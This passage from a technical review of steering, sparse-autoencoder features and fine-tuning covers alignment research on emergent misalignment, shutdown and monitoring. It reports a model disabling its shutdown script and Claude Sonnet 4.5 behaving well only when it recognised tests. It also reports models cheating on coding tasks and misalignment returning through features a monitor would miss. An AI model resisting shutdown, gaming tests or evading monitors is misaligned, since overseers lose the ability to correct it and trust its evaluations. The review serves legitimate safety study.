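These are large gains over LoRA with the same number of trained parameters, and accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was also slightly higher. However, a reply can count as safe without making sense. When asked how to smuggle drugs, one SAILS model began its reply with "Who is your favorite superhero?" The tests also don't show how often the models refuse harmless requests.

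The gains probably do not come from what the features mean. Ordinary LoRA starts with B at zero, so A receives no gradient until B has grown. Any 16 nonzero directions would remove that delay, but the comparison lacks a control that starts from random directions. Another result in the study supports this doubt. In the first seven layers of Gemma 2 2B, SAE activations barely separate safe answers from unsafe ones, yet starting from the features of layer 5 alone gave 95.4 per cent safe answers, compared with 87.6 per cent for LoRA and 96.8 per cent for the best combination of layers.

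Wang, Ma and colleagues argue mathematically for SAEs. Suppose safe and unsafe answers differ in r concepts, which span an r-dimensional space. A difference in means is a single direction, so it misses the other r − 1 dimensions, however much data one collects. An ideal SAE would give each concept its own feature and so recover all r dimensions. The argument is correct under its assumptions, but it compares SAEs only with a single steering vector. LoRA at rank 16 isn't limited to one direction, so the argument doesn't explain why LoRA did worse.

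The record is also weaker than the method's name suggests. The settings specify the top 30 per cent of features. If that means 30 per cent of a 16,000-entry dictionary, each of the 16 starting directions blends nearly 5,000 features. Training then rotates the space they span by 41 to 54 degrees, depending on the model, so the features describe the starting directions better than the trained ones. An extra penalty can limit the rotation to 10 to 13 degrees. On Gemma 2 2B, this lowered the share of safe answers from 96.8 to 95.2 per cent, which seems a small loss for anyone who wants to interpret the result.

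### Tracing misbehaviour that spreads

Features may be more useful for detecting unintended effects of training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, also occurs after training on bad medical, legal or financial advice.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer to study emergent misalignment. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or code, and took the 1,000 features whose activation rose most. They then steered with each feature and kept the ten that best controlled the misbehaviour. Adding these features' directions made the original model misbehave, and subtracting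 them made the misaligned models behave better.

The strongest feature, a "toxic persona" feature, was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Several others were related to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits.

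The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when bad answers made up 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code data. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, even though that model passed the main misalignment test. These results come from GPT-4o, a large commercial model, so they depend less on small open models than most of the evidence does.

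In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. From the 200 features that had risen most after training on bad advice in each domain, they chose about 30 per model with suspicious labels, such as jailbreaks, sarcasm or manipulation. As an added control, they steered three of the models with 50 random features from the same pool. The table gives the average rate of misaligned answers, with each feature at the best strength that kept the text coherent.

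| Model | Features chosen by label | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

So reading the labels helped considerably. The averages are low because only about a fifth of the chosen features had any such effect, though a few had a very large one. A jailbreak feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, while fine-tuning itself had produced them at most 35 per cent of the time. How much a feature's activation had risen didn't predict how well it steered, so the features that changed most are only candidates, and researchers still have to test them.

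Developers may not need the features to repair the damage, though. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. Training it instead on the same amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5 per cent. If such retraining is enough, the features would mainly help developers notice a problem that their tests had missed.

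### Blocking a direction during training

If a developer knows which direction carries an unwanted trait, it may be possible to keep the trait from forming. Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning for this in 2025. A person first inspects candidate directions and picks out the unwanted ones. During fine-tuning, the program then removes them from every hidden state:

h − RᵀRh

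As before, the rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors, and here they are the unwanted directions. If R has the single row (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h is (1, 2, 5), then Rh is 2.2, and the edit subtracts 2.2 times that row from h to give (−0.32, 0.24, 5), which has no component along the row. Training can't use that direction to lower the loss, so it has to fit the data another way. The developer only needs a direction to rule out, not examples of the good behaviour.

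*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) applied the same operation to Qwen 2.5 14B, but used contrasting prompts instead of an SAE to find the directions. The model processed the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as careful. Four directions per subject area captured most of the difference in the model's activations, and those for medicine, finance, sports and code overlapped heavily. Training on bad advice normally made 27.7 per cent of answers misaligned. Removing the shared directions throughout training reduced this to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent.

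Removing the directions during training reduced misalignment much more than removing them afterwards. When Nadaf removed them only after training, while the model was answering, misalignment fell by about a third. This supports the view that knowledge of a model's representations is more useful during training than afterwards. Removing the same directions from the weight gradient instead of the hidden states had no effect, for reasons that remain unclear.

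But the model also stopped learning the task, which was to give reckless advice. It gave such advice about 90 per cent of the time before the intervention and never afterwards. That may be unavoidable with a task like this. The test for task success uses the same ratings as the test for misalignment, so anything that makes the model behave well everywhere will count as a failure to learn. Even so, the experiment doesn't show that the intervention can prevent misalignment while still letting the model learn the task.

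Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, come closer to showing it. They chose 20 SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the original model with a misaligned one and steering with the candidates, much as the OpenAI researchers had. They then fine-tuned with LoRA and penalised growth in those features. For a feature linked to misbehaviour, the penalty on each token is

max(z_new − z_old, 0)²

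where z_old is its activation in the original model and z_new its activation in the model under training. If the activation rises from 2 to 5, the penalty is 9. If it falls to 1, there is no penalty. Features that normally hold misbehaviour back get the reverse treatment. Unlike projection, this leaves the original model's ordinary use of the features alone.

The models were trained on bad advice or vulnerable code in six areas and were meant to learn only that. Averaged over the six areas, one setting of the penalty cut misalignment elsewhere by 93 per cent. It also made incoherent answers 2.7 percentage points more common and reduced success at the intended task by about 4 per cent. The 20 features came from training on financial advice alone but also worked in the other areas.

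This is the best-controlled result for any of the training methods here. Plain LoRA is the same procedure with the penalty set to zero. Penalising random features, or those whose activation had risen most, gave a partial reduction or none. The improvement therefore depended on which features were penalised, and the steering tests were necessary for choosing them.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training for more passes over the data, however, misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one didn't prevent this. But restoring the original model's hidden state at that one layer while the model wrote its answer removed the misbehaviour completely, so the cause was already present in that layer's hidden state. A new search there found other features that could produce the misbehaviour, and penalising those as well kept misalignment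 lower. The misalignment had evidently returned through features other than the first 20, so someone monitoring only those 20 would probably have missed it.

### Adding the unwanted trait during training

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are difference-in-means vectors for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a developer can use these vectors to monitor a model's traits, or subtract one from a fine-tuned model to suppress a trait that training introduced. In preventative steering, the developer instead adds the vector for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards.

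Suppose the training data would be easier to predict if hidden states moved 3 units along the sycophancy direction. Normally, training changes the weights until they produce that shift. If a vector added to the hidden states during training already supplies it, there is little pressure on the weights to change, and removing the vector after training leaves a model that never learned the trait.

By the same reasoning, subtracting the vector during training should backfire, because the weights would have to compensate for it. Nadaf cites a 2026 result from Drake and Eberstadt that fits this prediction. Steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent, while a random vector of the same size lowered it. Each condition had only one training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

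Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with preventative steering and found that it reduced misalignment more at comparable success on the intended task. It also did better than steering the model after fine-tuning and than penalizing departures from the original model's predictions. But a persona vector takes far less preparation, because it doesn't require an SAE or a misaligned model for comparison.

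Developers can also use persona vectors to screen data before training. They measure how far each example's hidden states lie along the trait's direction and inspect the examples that stand out. Vetter and colleagues tried something similar with SAE features, searching a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment. They found many stories about villains and domination, but fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the format or the machine-written phrasing matters as well as the subject, so a filter based on features alone would discard a lot of harmless text.

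### Rewards computed from hidden states

Reinforcement learning needs a score for everything the model tries, and scoring takes a lot of resources when it means checking facts. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) propose to get the score from the model's hidden states, because these may contain information about whether a claim is doubtful even when the model states it confidently. They use probes (small classifiers), while the other methods use SAE features or steering vectors.

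Their model was the chat version of Gemma 3 12B, and the aim was to reduce hallucinations, or false claims, in long answers:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with access to web search, labels the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not. Probes learn to find claims and predict these labels.
2. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma chooses whether to keep it, retract it or correct it, and writes a suitable passage.
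3. Two further probes, which also learned from Gemini's labels, estimate whether the retraction or correction is a good one. Their estimate, multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, is the reward.

The full system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which seems to make it more careful in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The system also generated 32 candidate corrections each time and used the probes to pick the best. The untrained model with the same monitor and inserted corrections made roughly 30 per cent fewer false claims, so about half the benefit required no reinforcement learning.

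The trained model's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so making fewer claims doesn't explain its gain in accuracy. The clearest advantage was cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 training steps with Gemini as the judge would have cost about $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800. Probes were also better than Gemma's own written ratings for choosing among candidate corrections, by nearly 15 percentage points when there were 256 candidates. The study didn't include a reinforcement learning run with a conventional judge, so it doesn't show how much quality is lost by using the cheaper reward.

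In this design, interpretability makes training more efficient but doesn't make the resulting changes to the model readable. People know what each probe is supposed to detect, but the training changes ordinary weights, which are as hard to interpret as before.

A model trained against a probe might learn to fool it, much as training got around BLOCK-EM's penalty. Prasad and colleagues guard against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can raise its score only by writing different text, not by changing its hidden states. After 360 steps, the probes still picked out good corrections as well as before, whether they ran on the original model or the trained one. Nobody has yet tried this method with much longer training, which is when BLOCK-EM failed.

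## The case for prompting and ordinary fine-tuning

A developer who wants a model to behave differently usually rewrites the prompt first and, if that isn't enough, fine-tunes the weights. Sceptics of representation editing think developers should keep doing this. A prompt takes minutes to write, fine-tuning runs on mature software, and neither requires a search for the right layer or steering strength. An edit to the hidden states therefore has to give clearly better results to justify the extra work. The sceptics think such edits rarely have, and that those built from SAE features have done worst.

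Some earlier results already favour prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA did better than LoReFT on arithmetic and in most later retests, and naming the target language in a prompt made models translate into it more reliably than steering did. Each of those experiments compared a few methods on a few tasks, whereas AxBench, the study sceptics cite most, compared a dozen methods on hundreds of concepts.

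### The AxBench comparison

Wu and colleagues drew 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A typical label is "terms related to programming errors and error handling". Each concept had 144 training examples. In half of them, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, worked the concept into its answer to an instruction. In the other half, the Gemma model answered unrelated instructions as usual. The data for one concept cost less than a cent.

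The benchmark tests detection and steering separately. For detection, each method scores texts by how strongly they express a concept. Some texts are deliberately confusing; if the concept is about rivers, one might use "bank" in the financial sense. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method.

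For steering, the model has to work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. As in the RePS experiments, a language model (here GPT-4o-mini) rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f), and the score is the harmonic mean:

3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f) = 3cif ÷ (ci + cf + if)

Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, the instruction asks how to boil an egg, and the answer is a fluent paragraph about the bridge that never mentions eggs. Its ratings are 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency. The average is 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0 because the product cif is 0. If the answer had said a little about eggs and earned a 1 for the instruction, it would have scored 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5. A method therefore can't score well by making the model ignore the user or write disconnected words about the topic.

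For each concept and steering method, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five instructions and scored the best one on five others. Prompts and fine-tuned models had no strength to tune. The table gives each model's scores averaged over its two layers, the overall average, and the AUROC for detection. An SAE feature "chosen by label" is the one whose label supplied the concept. One "chosen by examples" is the feature that best separated training examples with the concept from those without it.

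| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Steering, average | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | – | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
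| SAE feature chosen by examples | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting steered best on average, but its lead came entirely from the larger model. LoReFT matched it on Gemma 2 2B. When the model was Gemma 2 9B instead, prompting's score rose by half, while the other methods barely improved or got worse.

Wu and colleagues also compared each method with the label-chosen SAE feature on each concept, counting a tie as half a win. Prompting won 94.5 per cent of the time, LoRA 82.5 per cent, ReFT-r1 81.8 per cent and difference in means only 58.7 per cent. Difference in means may look weak partly because it and the SAE feature often both scored zero, which counted as a tie.

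Steering with SAE features usually failed completely. Its average rating was 0.165, even at the best strength. Because ratings are whole numbers, each answer scored either 0 or at least 1, so at least 83 per cent of the steered answers must have scored 0. Prompting also scored 0 on at least 28 per cent of answers from the smaller model.

The results were quite different for detection, where difference in means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 did about equally well. SAE features chosen by label did badly, but using examples to choose them raised their score from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary therefore usually contained a feature that tracked the concept better than the one chosen by label. However, the features that were better for detection were no better for steering. The linear probe, one of the best methods for detection, was also one of the worst for steering.

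The detection scores may flatter every method. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini's texts contain telltale vocabulary.

All these SAE results come from adding the feature's decoder direction. Clamping, which was used to make Golden Gate Claude, did even worse, with an average steering score of 0.088.

### How far AxBench supports the sceptics

AxBench favours prompting more clearly than it favours fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues list LoReFT among their fine-tuning baselines, but it can be counted as a representation edit because it changes hidden states and leaves the weights alone. It beat LoRA by 0.741 to 0.615. Full fine-tuning did slightly better than LoRA, but the researchers had the resources to test it on only 20 concepts and only on the smaller model. Even ReFT-r1, which steers with a single vector, almost equalled LoRA at layer 10 of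 Gemma 2 2B, scoring 0.633 to LoRA's 0.637.

Prompts work well because developers train chat models to follow instructions, and "include this concept in your answer" is an instruction, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. A sceptic of representation editing can accept this explanation, since the developer has already done that training and everyone else may as well use it. But it also suggests that prompts should work less well in some cases, for example with base models or when users try to override the system prompt. In the RePS experiments, a trained vector resisted such users much better than a system prompt did.

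GPT-4o-mini also gave the prompts in AxBench an advantage. It was told to write each one so that the model would bring up the concept even where it seemed out of place, and it could add worked examples. GPT-4o-mini also produced half the training examples and judged all the answers, so a method may have scored higher just by producing the kind of answers GPT-4o-mini tends to rate highly.

Defenders of SAEs object mainly to the labels. Wu and colleagues concede that the automatic labelling tends to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. If a label is wrong, the benchmark tests the feature on something it never represented, while the supervised methods learn from 144 examples of what the judge will score. Wrong labels must explain some of the poor results, but choosing features by examples should have corrected for them, and steering didn't improve. For Gemma 2 2B, the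 researchers steered the chat version with SAEs trained on the base version, but this mismatch isn't a sufficient explanation either, because the SAEs for the 9B model were trained on its chat version and steered no better. Other researchers have since disputed the verdict on SAE features, including in a 2026 rebuttal.

I would put more weight on how the researchers trained the vectors.

Wu and colleagues chose the settings for most methods using the detection test, at one fixed strength, and they acknowledge that this may understate how well the methods steer. The effect can be very large. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a vector they trained with the ordinary prediction loss scored 0.024. In the later RePS study, the same kind of vector scored 0.79 on the same benchmark, which was closer to prompting but still below it.

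The task is also rather artificial. AxBench measures how well a method forces a topic into unrelated text, such as the Golden Gate Bridge into an answer about eggs. Few developers want this, and a method's score may be a poor guide to how well it would improve a model's reasoning or reduce its false claims.

AxBench weakens one practical argument for SAEs, that they are a cheap source of ready-made directions. Training data for 16,000 concepts costs about $130, and Wu and colleagues released difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 vectors for roughly that many. They also trained a model to produce a ReFT-r1 vector from a concept's description alone. On new concepts, these vectors scored 0.47 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.63 for ordinary ReFT-r1 and 0.19 for SAE features. But someone still has to think of each concept first, and here the list came from an SAE.

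### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose team had produced Gemma Scope, reported disappointing results from a test of their own SAEs. The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They chose it because people care about it for reasons unrelated to interpretability and because SAEs plausibly had an advantage there.

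A linear probe can use any pattern in the hidden state, including patterns that appear in the training data only by accident. The researchers expected a probe restricted to a few SAE features to rely less on accidental patterns and so work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some prompts looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

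The results contradicted the prediction. The linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 features could, and they also worked on new prompts of the familiar kind but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The original SAEs had not been trained on the model's own chat replies, so the researchers trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

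The SAEs caused part of the trouble by discarding useful information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real hidden state, its AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The model may also not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would perform poorly. They couldn't tell how much each factor contributed.

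Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and their evidence is stronger because it covers 113 classification tasks instead of one. An example task is deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They also tried scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, where they thought SAEs might help. SAEs occasionally won on a dataset, but adding them to a pool of ordinary classifiers gave no consistent improvement. The researchers recall in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they repeatedly saw promising SAE results until they found a stronger baseline.

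These experiments test detection, so they are only indirect evidence about steering. They are more relevant to training methods that rely on detectors, such as those that monitor a model for an unwanted trait or compute rewards from hidden states. A plain linear probe seems the better default for those methods.

Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to basic research on SAEs because they suspected that the field had invested too much in them, though they didn't think SAEs were useless. In the team's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still describe the results on practical tasks as "primarily negative" and report that most of the effort has moved to other topics. Linear probes fared better, and the team helped build them into Gemini's protections against misuse.

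The team nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. McDougall and colleagues explain that many researchers had begun using SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviour. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every SAE for a base model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat model. Outside researchers can therefore check whether poorly matched SAEs caused some of the earlier failures.

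### Trying the simple methods first

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of 2025, the same team advises researchers to spend a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything more elaborate. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal, with a warning that it would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers explained and corrected this behaviour without needing to examine hidden states. They read the model's written reasoning and found that its instructions conflicted and that it sometimes put the maths first. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

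The Google DeepMind team counts steering among the simple methods, and its other main example is a success for steering. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of zero because it had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. A prompt seems poorly suited to this, since telling a model that it isn't in a test might well make it suspect one. SAE features did no better than the plain vector. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites the case as evidence that simple steering can beat more complex methods. Google DeepMind's scepticism is thus much more about SAEs than about steering, and this evidence comes from a leading commercial model instead of a small open one.

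### Using SAEs for discovery

Peng and colleagues think that in all the negative results, researchers named a concept first and then used the SAE to detect or produce it. Anyone who can name a concept can also write a prompt about it or collect examples of it, so the SAE is being compared with methods that use this knowledge. For detection, the SAE is at a disadvantage because its reconstruction can't contain more information than the hidden state it came from. When nobody knows which concept matters, nobody can write the prompt or collect the examples, but an SAE can still supply a list of candidates to search.

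In a 2025 study, Movva and colleagues wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. More of the resulting hypotheses were statistically significant than with methods that used no SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. In another 2025 study, Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of SAEs to examine a model writing a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the second line, which ended with that word. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and further experiments confirmed it.

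Unreliable features do less harm when researchers use them only to suggest hypotheses. Once a feature has suggested that headlines about protests attract clicks, researchers can label the headlines directly and test the idea without the feature. If they steer with the feature instead, its flaws affect everything the model writes.

The work on emergent misalignment fits this account well. The OpenAI researchers found the toxic persona feature without naming it in advance, but they could repair the model with ordinary training.

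Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their argument won't impress people who think the most important problems involve known concepts. Adapting a model usually does involve known concepts, because developers generally know what behaviour they want. They need to discover unknown concepts mainly when the model has learned something they didn't intend, or when the training data contain an unnoticed flaw.

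SAEs can reveal flaws in a dataset, but linear probes can too. While preparing their test for harmful intent, Smith and colleagues found that an SAE feature for question marks separated the harmless prompts from the harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training any probes, so the linear probe benefited as well, and the published comparison may understate what SAEs contributed. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE, by reading the texts that activated a linear probe most strongly.

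An SAE trained on one model can help check the training data for another model that has no SAE, because the flaws are in the data. A developer could run the training examples through Gemma 2, look for features that distinguish good answers from bad ones but are irrelevant to quality, correct the examples, and then fine-tune a much larger model on them.

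## Whether editing activations is equivalent to editing weights

Steering and fine-tuning, which benchmarks treat as competing methods, may do much the same thing inside the model. A change to a layer's weights affects the output only by changing hidden states. For any given text, adding the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' hidden states to the original's therefore has exactly the same effect as fine-tuning. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, call this edit the oracle. It has no practical use, because computing it requires the fine-tuned model. The open question is whether a much simpler edit, such as adding one fixed vector per layer, can replace fine-tuning and still work on texts that weren't used to create it.

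### A steering vector is a change to the bias

Much of a transformer consists of linear steps, which multiply a vector h by a matrix W and may add a fixed vector b, called a bias. The output is Wh + b. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write three kinds of adaptation as changes to this formula:

| Method | New output | What the method adds |
|---|---|---|
| Direct weight change | (W + ΔW)h + b + Δb | ΔWh + Δb |
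| LoRA | (W + BA)h + b | BAh |
| Steering vector | Wh + b + αv | αv |

Adding a steering vector at every token is exactly equivalent to changing the bias. LoRA instead adds the vector BAh, which depends on the input h. Suppose the width is 3, A is the row (0, 0, 1) and B is the column (2, 0, 0). For h = (1, 2, 5), LoRA adds (10, 0, 0), and for h = (1, 2, 2) it adds (4, 0, 0).

The algebra shows that adding a steering vector is exactly equivalent to one kind of parameter change, but not that it can do everything other kinds can. In the example, a fixed vector could replace LoRA if the third component of h were always close to 4, but would do badly if that component ranged from −100 to 100. How much LoRA's added vector varies in real models has to be measured.

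### Preference and utility

Xu and colleagues compared the three methods at different strengths, multiplying LoRA's update and the direct weight change by α as well. They wanted to separate two effects that a single score mixes up: how far the model leans towards the concept, and whether it still does the task. For each prompt they took a pair of answers, such as a restaurant review that praises the food and one that complains about it. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

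preference = log(P₊ ÷ P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) ÷ (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Suppose P₊ is 0.06 and P₋ is 0.02 before the edit. Preference is log 3, or 1.1, and utility is −2.4. If the edit changes the probabilities to 0.009 and 0.001, preference rises to 2.2 and utility falls to −4.6. The model now favours praise more strongly but is much less likely to write either review.

This definition of utility is rather narrow. It counts only two particular answers, so a model would also lose utility if it switched to an equally good review in different words. The split assumes that preference and utility are independent.

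The experiments used the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with one edited layer in each. The curves looked similar for all three methods. As the strength grew from zero, the preference curve rose in nearly a straight line, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest at or near zero strength and fell on both sides before levelling off.

### Why strong edits damage the output

Xu and colleagues explain the curves with a geometric picture. During training, a model's hidden states occupy only a limited region of the space, which they call a manifold, and the later layers learn to process states from that region. A small edit keeps the hidden state in or near the region. A large one pushes it out, and the later layers can no longer decode it reliably. The formula for this loss of validity is

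D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² ÷ L)^(−p)

where α₀ is the strength at which the edited state is closest to the region, L sets how far it can move before trouble starts, and p sets how quickly validity then falls. Preference and utility follow

preference = (kα + c) × D(α) + b₁

utility = u × D(α) + b₂

where k measures how well the edit lines up with the direction for the concept, and the other letters are constants. With k = 1, u = 5, L = 100, p = ½ and the remaining constants at zero, the formulas give these values:

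| Strength | Validity D | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 4.90 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 7.07 | 3.54 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 9.49 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 9.95 | 0.50 |

Increasing the strength from 30 to 100 raises preference by less than half a point but removes two-thirds of the remaining utility.

The formulas fit the measurements well, usually explaining more than 95 per cent of the variation in preference and utility. But the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, because α₀, L and p take separate values for positive and negative strengths, and it is easy to fit a smooth curve with that many. A harder test is to fit the curve on training prompts and use it to predict the results on test prompts. On ten AxBench concepts in Gemma, the utility curves for vectors and LoRA explained at least 95 per cent of the variation in this test. The preference curves for vectors explained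 65 to 75 per cent. For LoRA trained with the ordinary prediction loss, the preference curve did worse than guessing the average, and for direct weight changes it did much worse. This may be partly because the test set had only eight prompts per concept.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't confirm the geometry, because the fits don't measure how far an edited state lies from ordinary ones. A simpler mechanism also gives the same curve. Transformers rescale each hidden state to a standard length before passing it to the next component. Take a hidden state of length 10 and add α times a perpendicular vector of length 1. The sum has length √(100 + α²), so after rescaling to length 1, its component along the vector is α ÷ √(100 + α²), which is exactly the preference column in the table divided by 10. The original hidden state shrinks by the factor D, so the edit weakens the information it carried about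 the text. This calculation is exact only for an edit just before the output, but it shows that levelling off doesn't require a special region of valid states.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) examines next-token probabilities instead, and finds a range of strengths in which tokens related to the concept are still gaining probability while others are already losing it. In practice, developers have to find the usable range by testing. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, recommends setting a limit on how much ability the model may lose, then choosing the edit with the largest effect within that limit. The limit protects only the abilities the developer measures. Edits that stayed within it on the chosen benchmarks still damaged abilities that Raj tested separately.

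### The same training for vectors and weights

If utility falls off in the same way for every method, one remedy might work for all of them. Xu and colleagues propose a training objective called SPLIT, which minimises

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ × max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

L₊ and L₋ are the prediction losses on the answers with and without the concept. The first two terms keep both answers probable, which preserves utility. The preference equals L₋ − L₊, and the last term raises it until it reaches the margin θ. If θ is 3 and the preference is 1, this term is 2γ, and it falls to zero once the preference reaches 3.

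The table gives scores on the ten AxBench concepts for Gemma 2 9B, on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2. The unedited model scored 0.50.

| Training objective | Direct weight change | LoRA | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (difference in means) | – | – | 1.06 |
| Prediction loss | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| RePS | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| SPLIT | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

A well-trained vector did as well as LoRA. On Qwen, the vector trained with SPLIT scored 1.65 and the LoRA scored 1.64. There were only 80 test prompts, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are meaningless, and SPLIT's advantage over RePS is doubtful except for vectors.

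The choice of objective mattered more than whether the edit was a vector or a weight change. An objective modelled on BiPO, the earlier preference method, scored between 0.56 and 0.63 in all three columns. Difference in means also did badly on a personality test, raising accuracy only from 50 to 53 per cent, while the vector trained with SPLIT reached 99 per cent. Some of the gap between steering and fine-tuning in other studies may therefore come from comparing computed edits with trained ones.

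The comparison put LoRA at a disadvantage because Xu and colleagues applied it to one matrix in one layer, while developers usually adapt many matrices in every layer. The experiment is good evidence that a vector can match a weight update at the same place in the model, but weaker evidence that one vector can match typical fine-tuning.

### Which edit can copy a change to the MLP

Adila and colleagues ask where in a layer an edit has to go to reproduce fine-tuning. They start with the MLP. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use a gated version, which multiplies the hidden state by two matrices instead of one, applies the nonlinear function φ to one of the results, and multiplies the two lists together component by component:

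m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

output = W_d m

They then work out the first-order effect of a small change, meaning that they keep the terms proportional to the change and drop its squares and products. Adding Δh to the hidden state before the MLP changes the output by about

W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

where φ′ is the slope of φ. Fine-tuning the three matrices changes it by about

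W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)] + ΔW_d m

The brackets have the same form. The term left over is ΔW_d m, which comes from changing the MLP's output matrix, W_d. An edit before the MLP can't reproduce this term, because its effect still passes through the old W_d. An edit after the MLP can, because it adds to the output directly.

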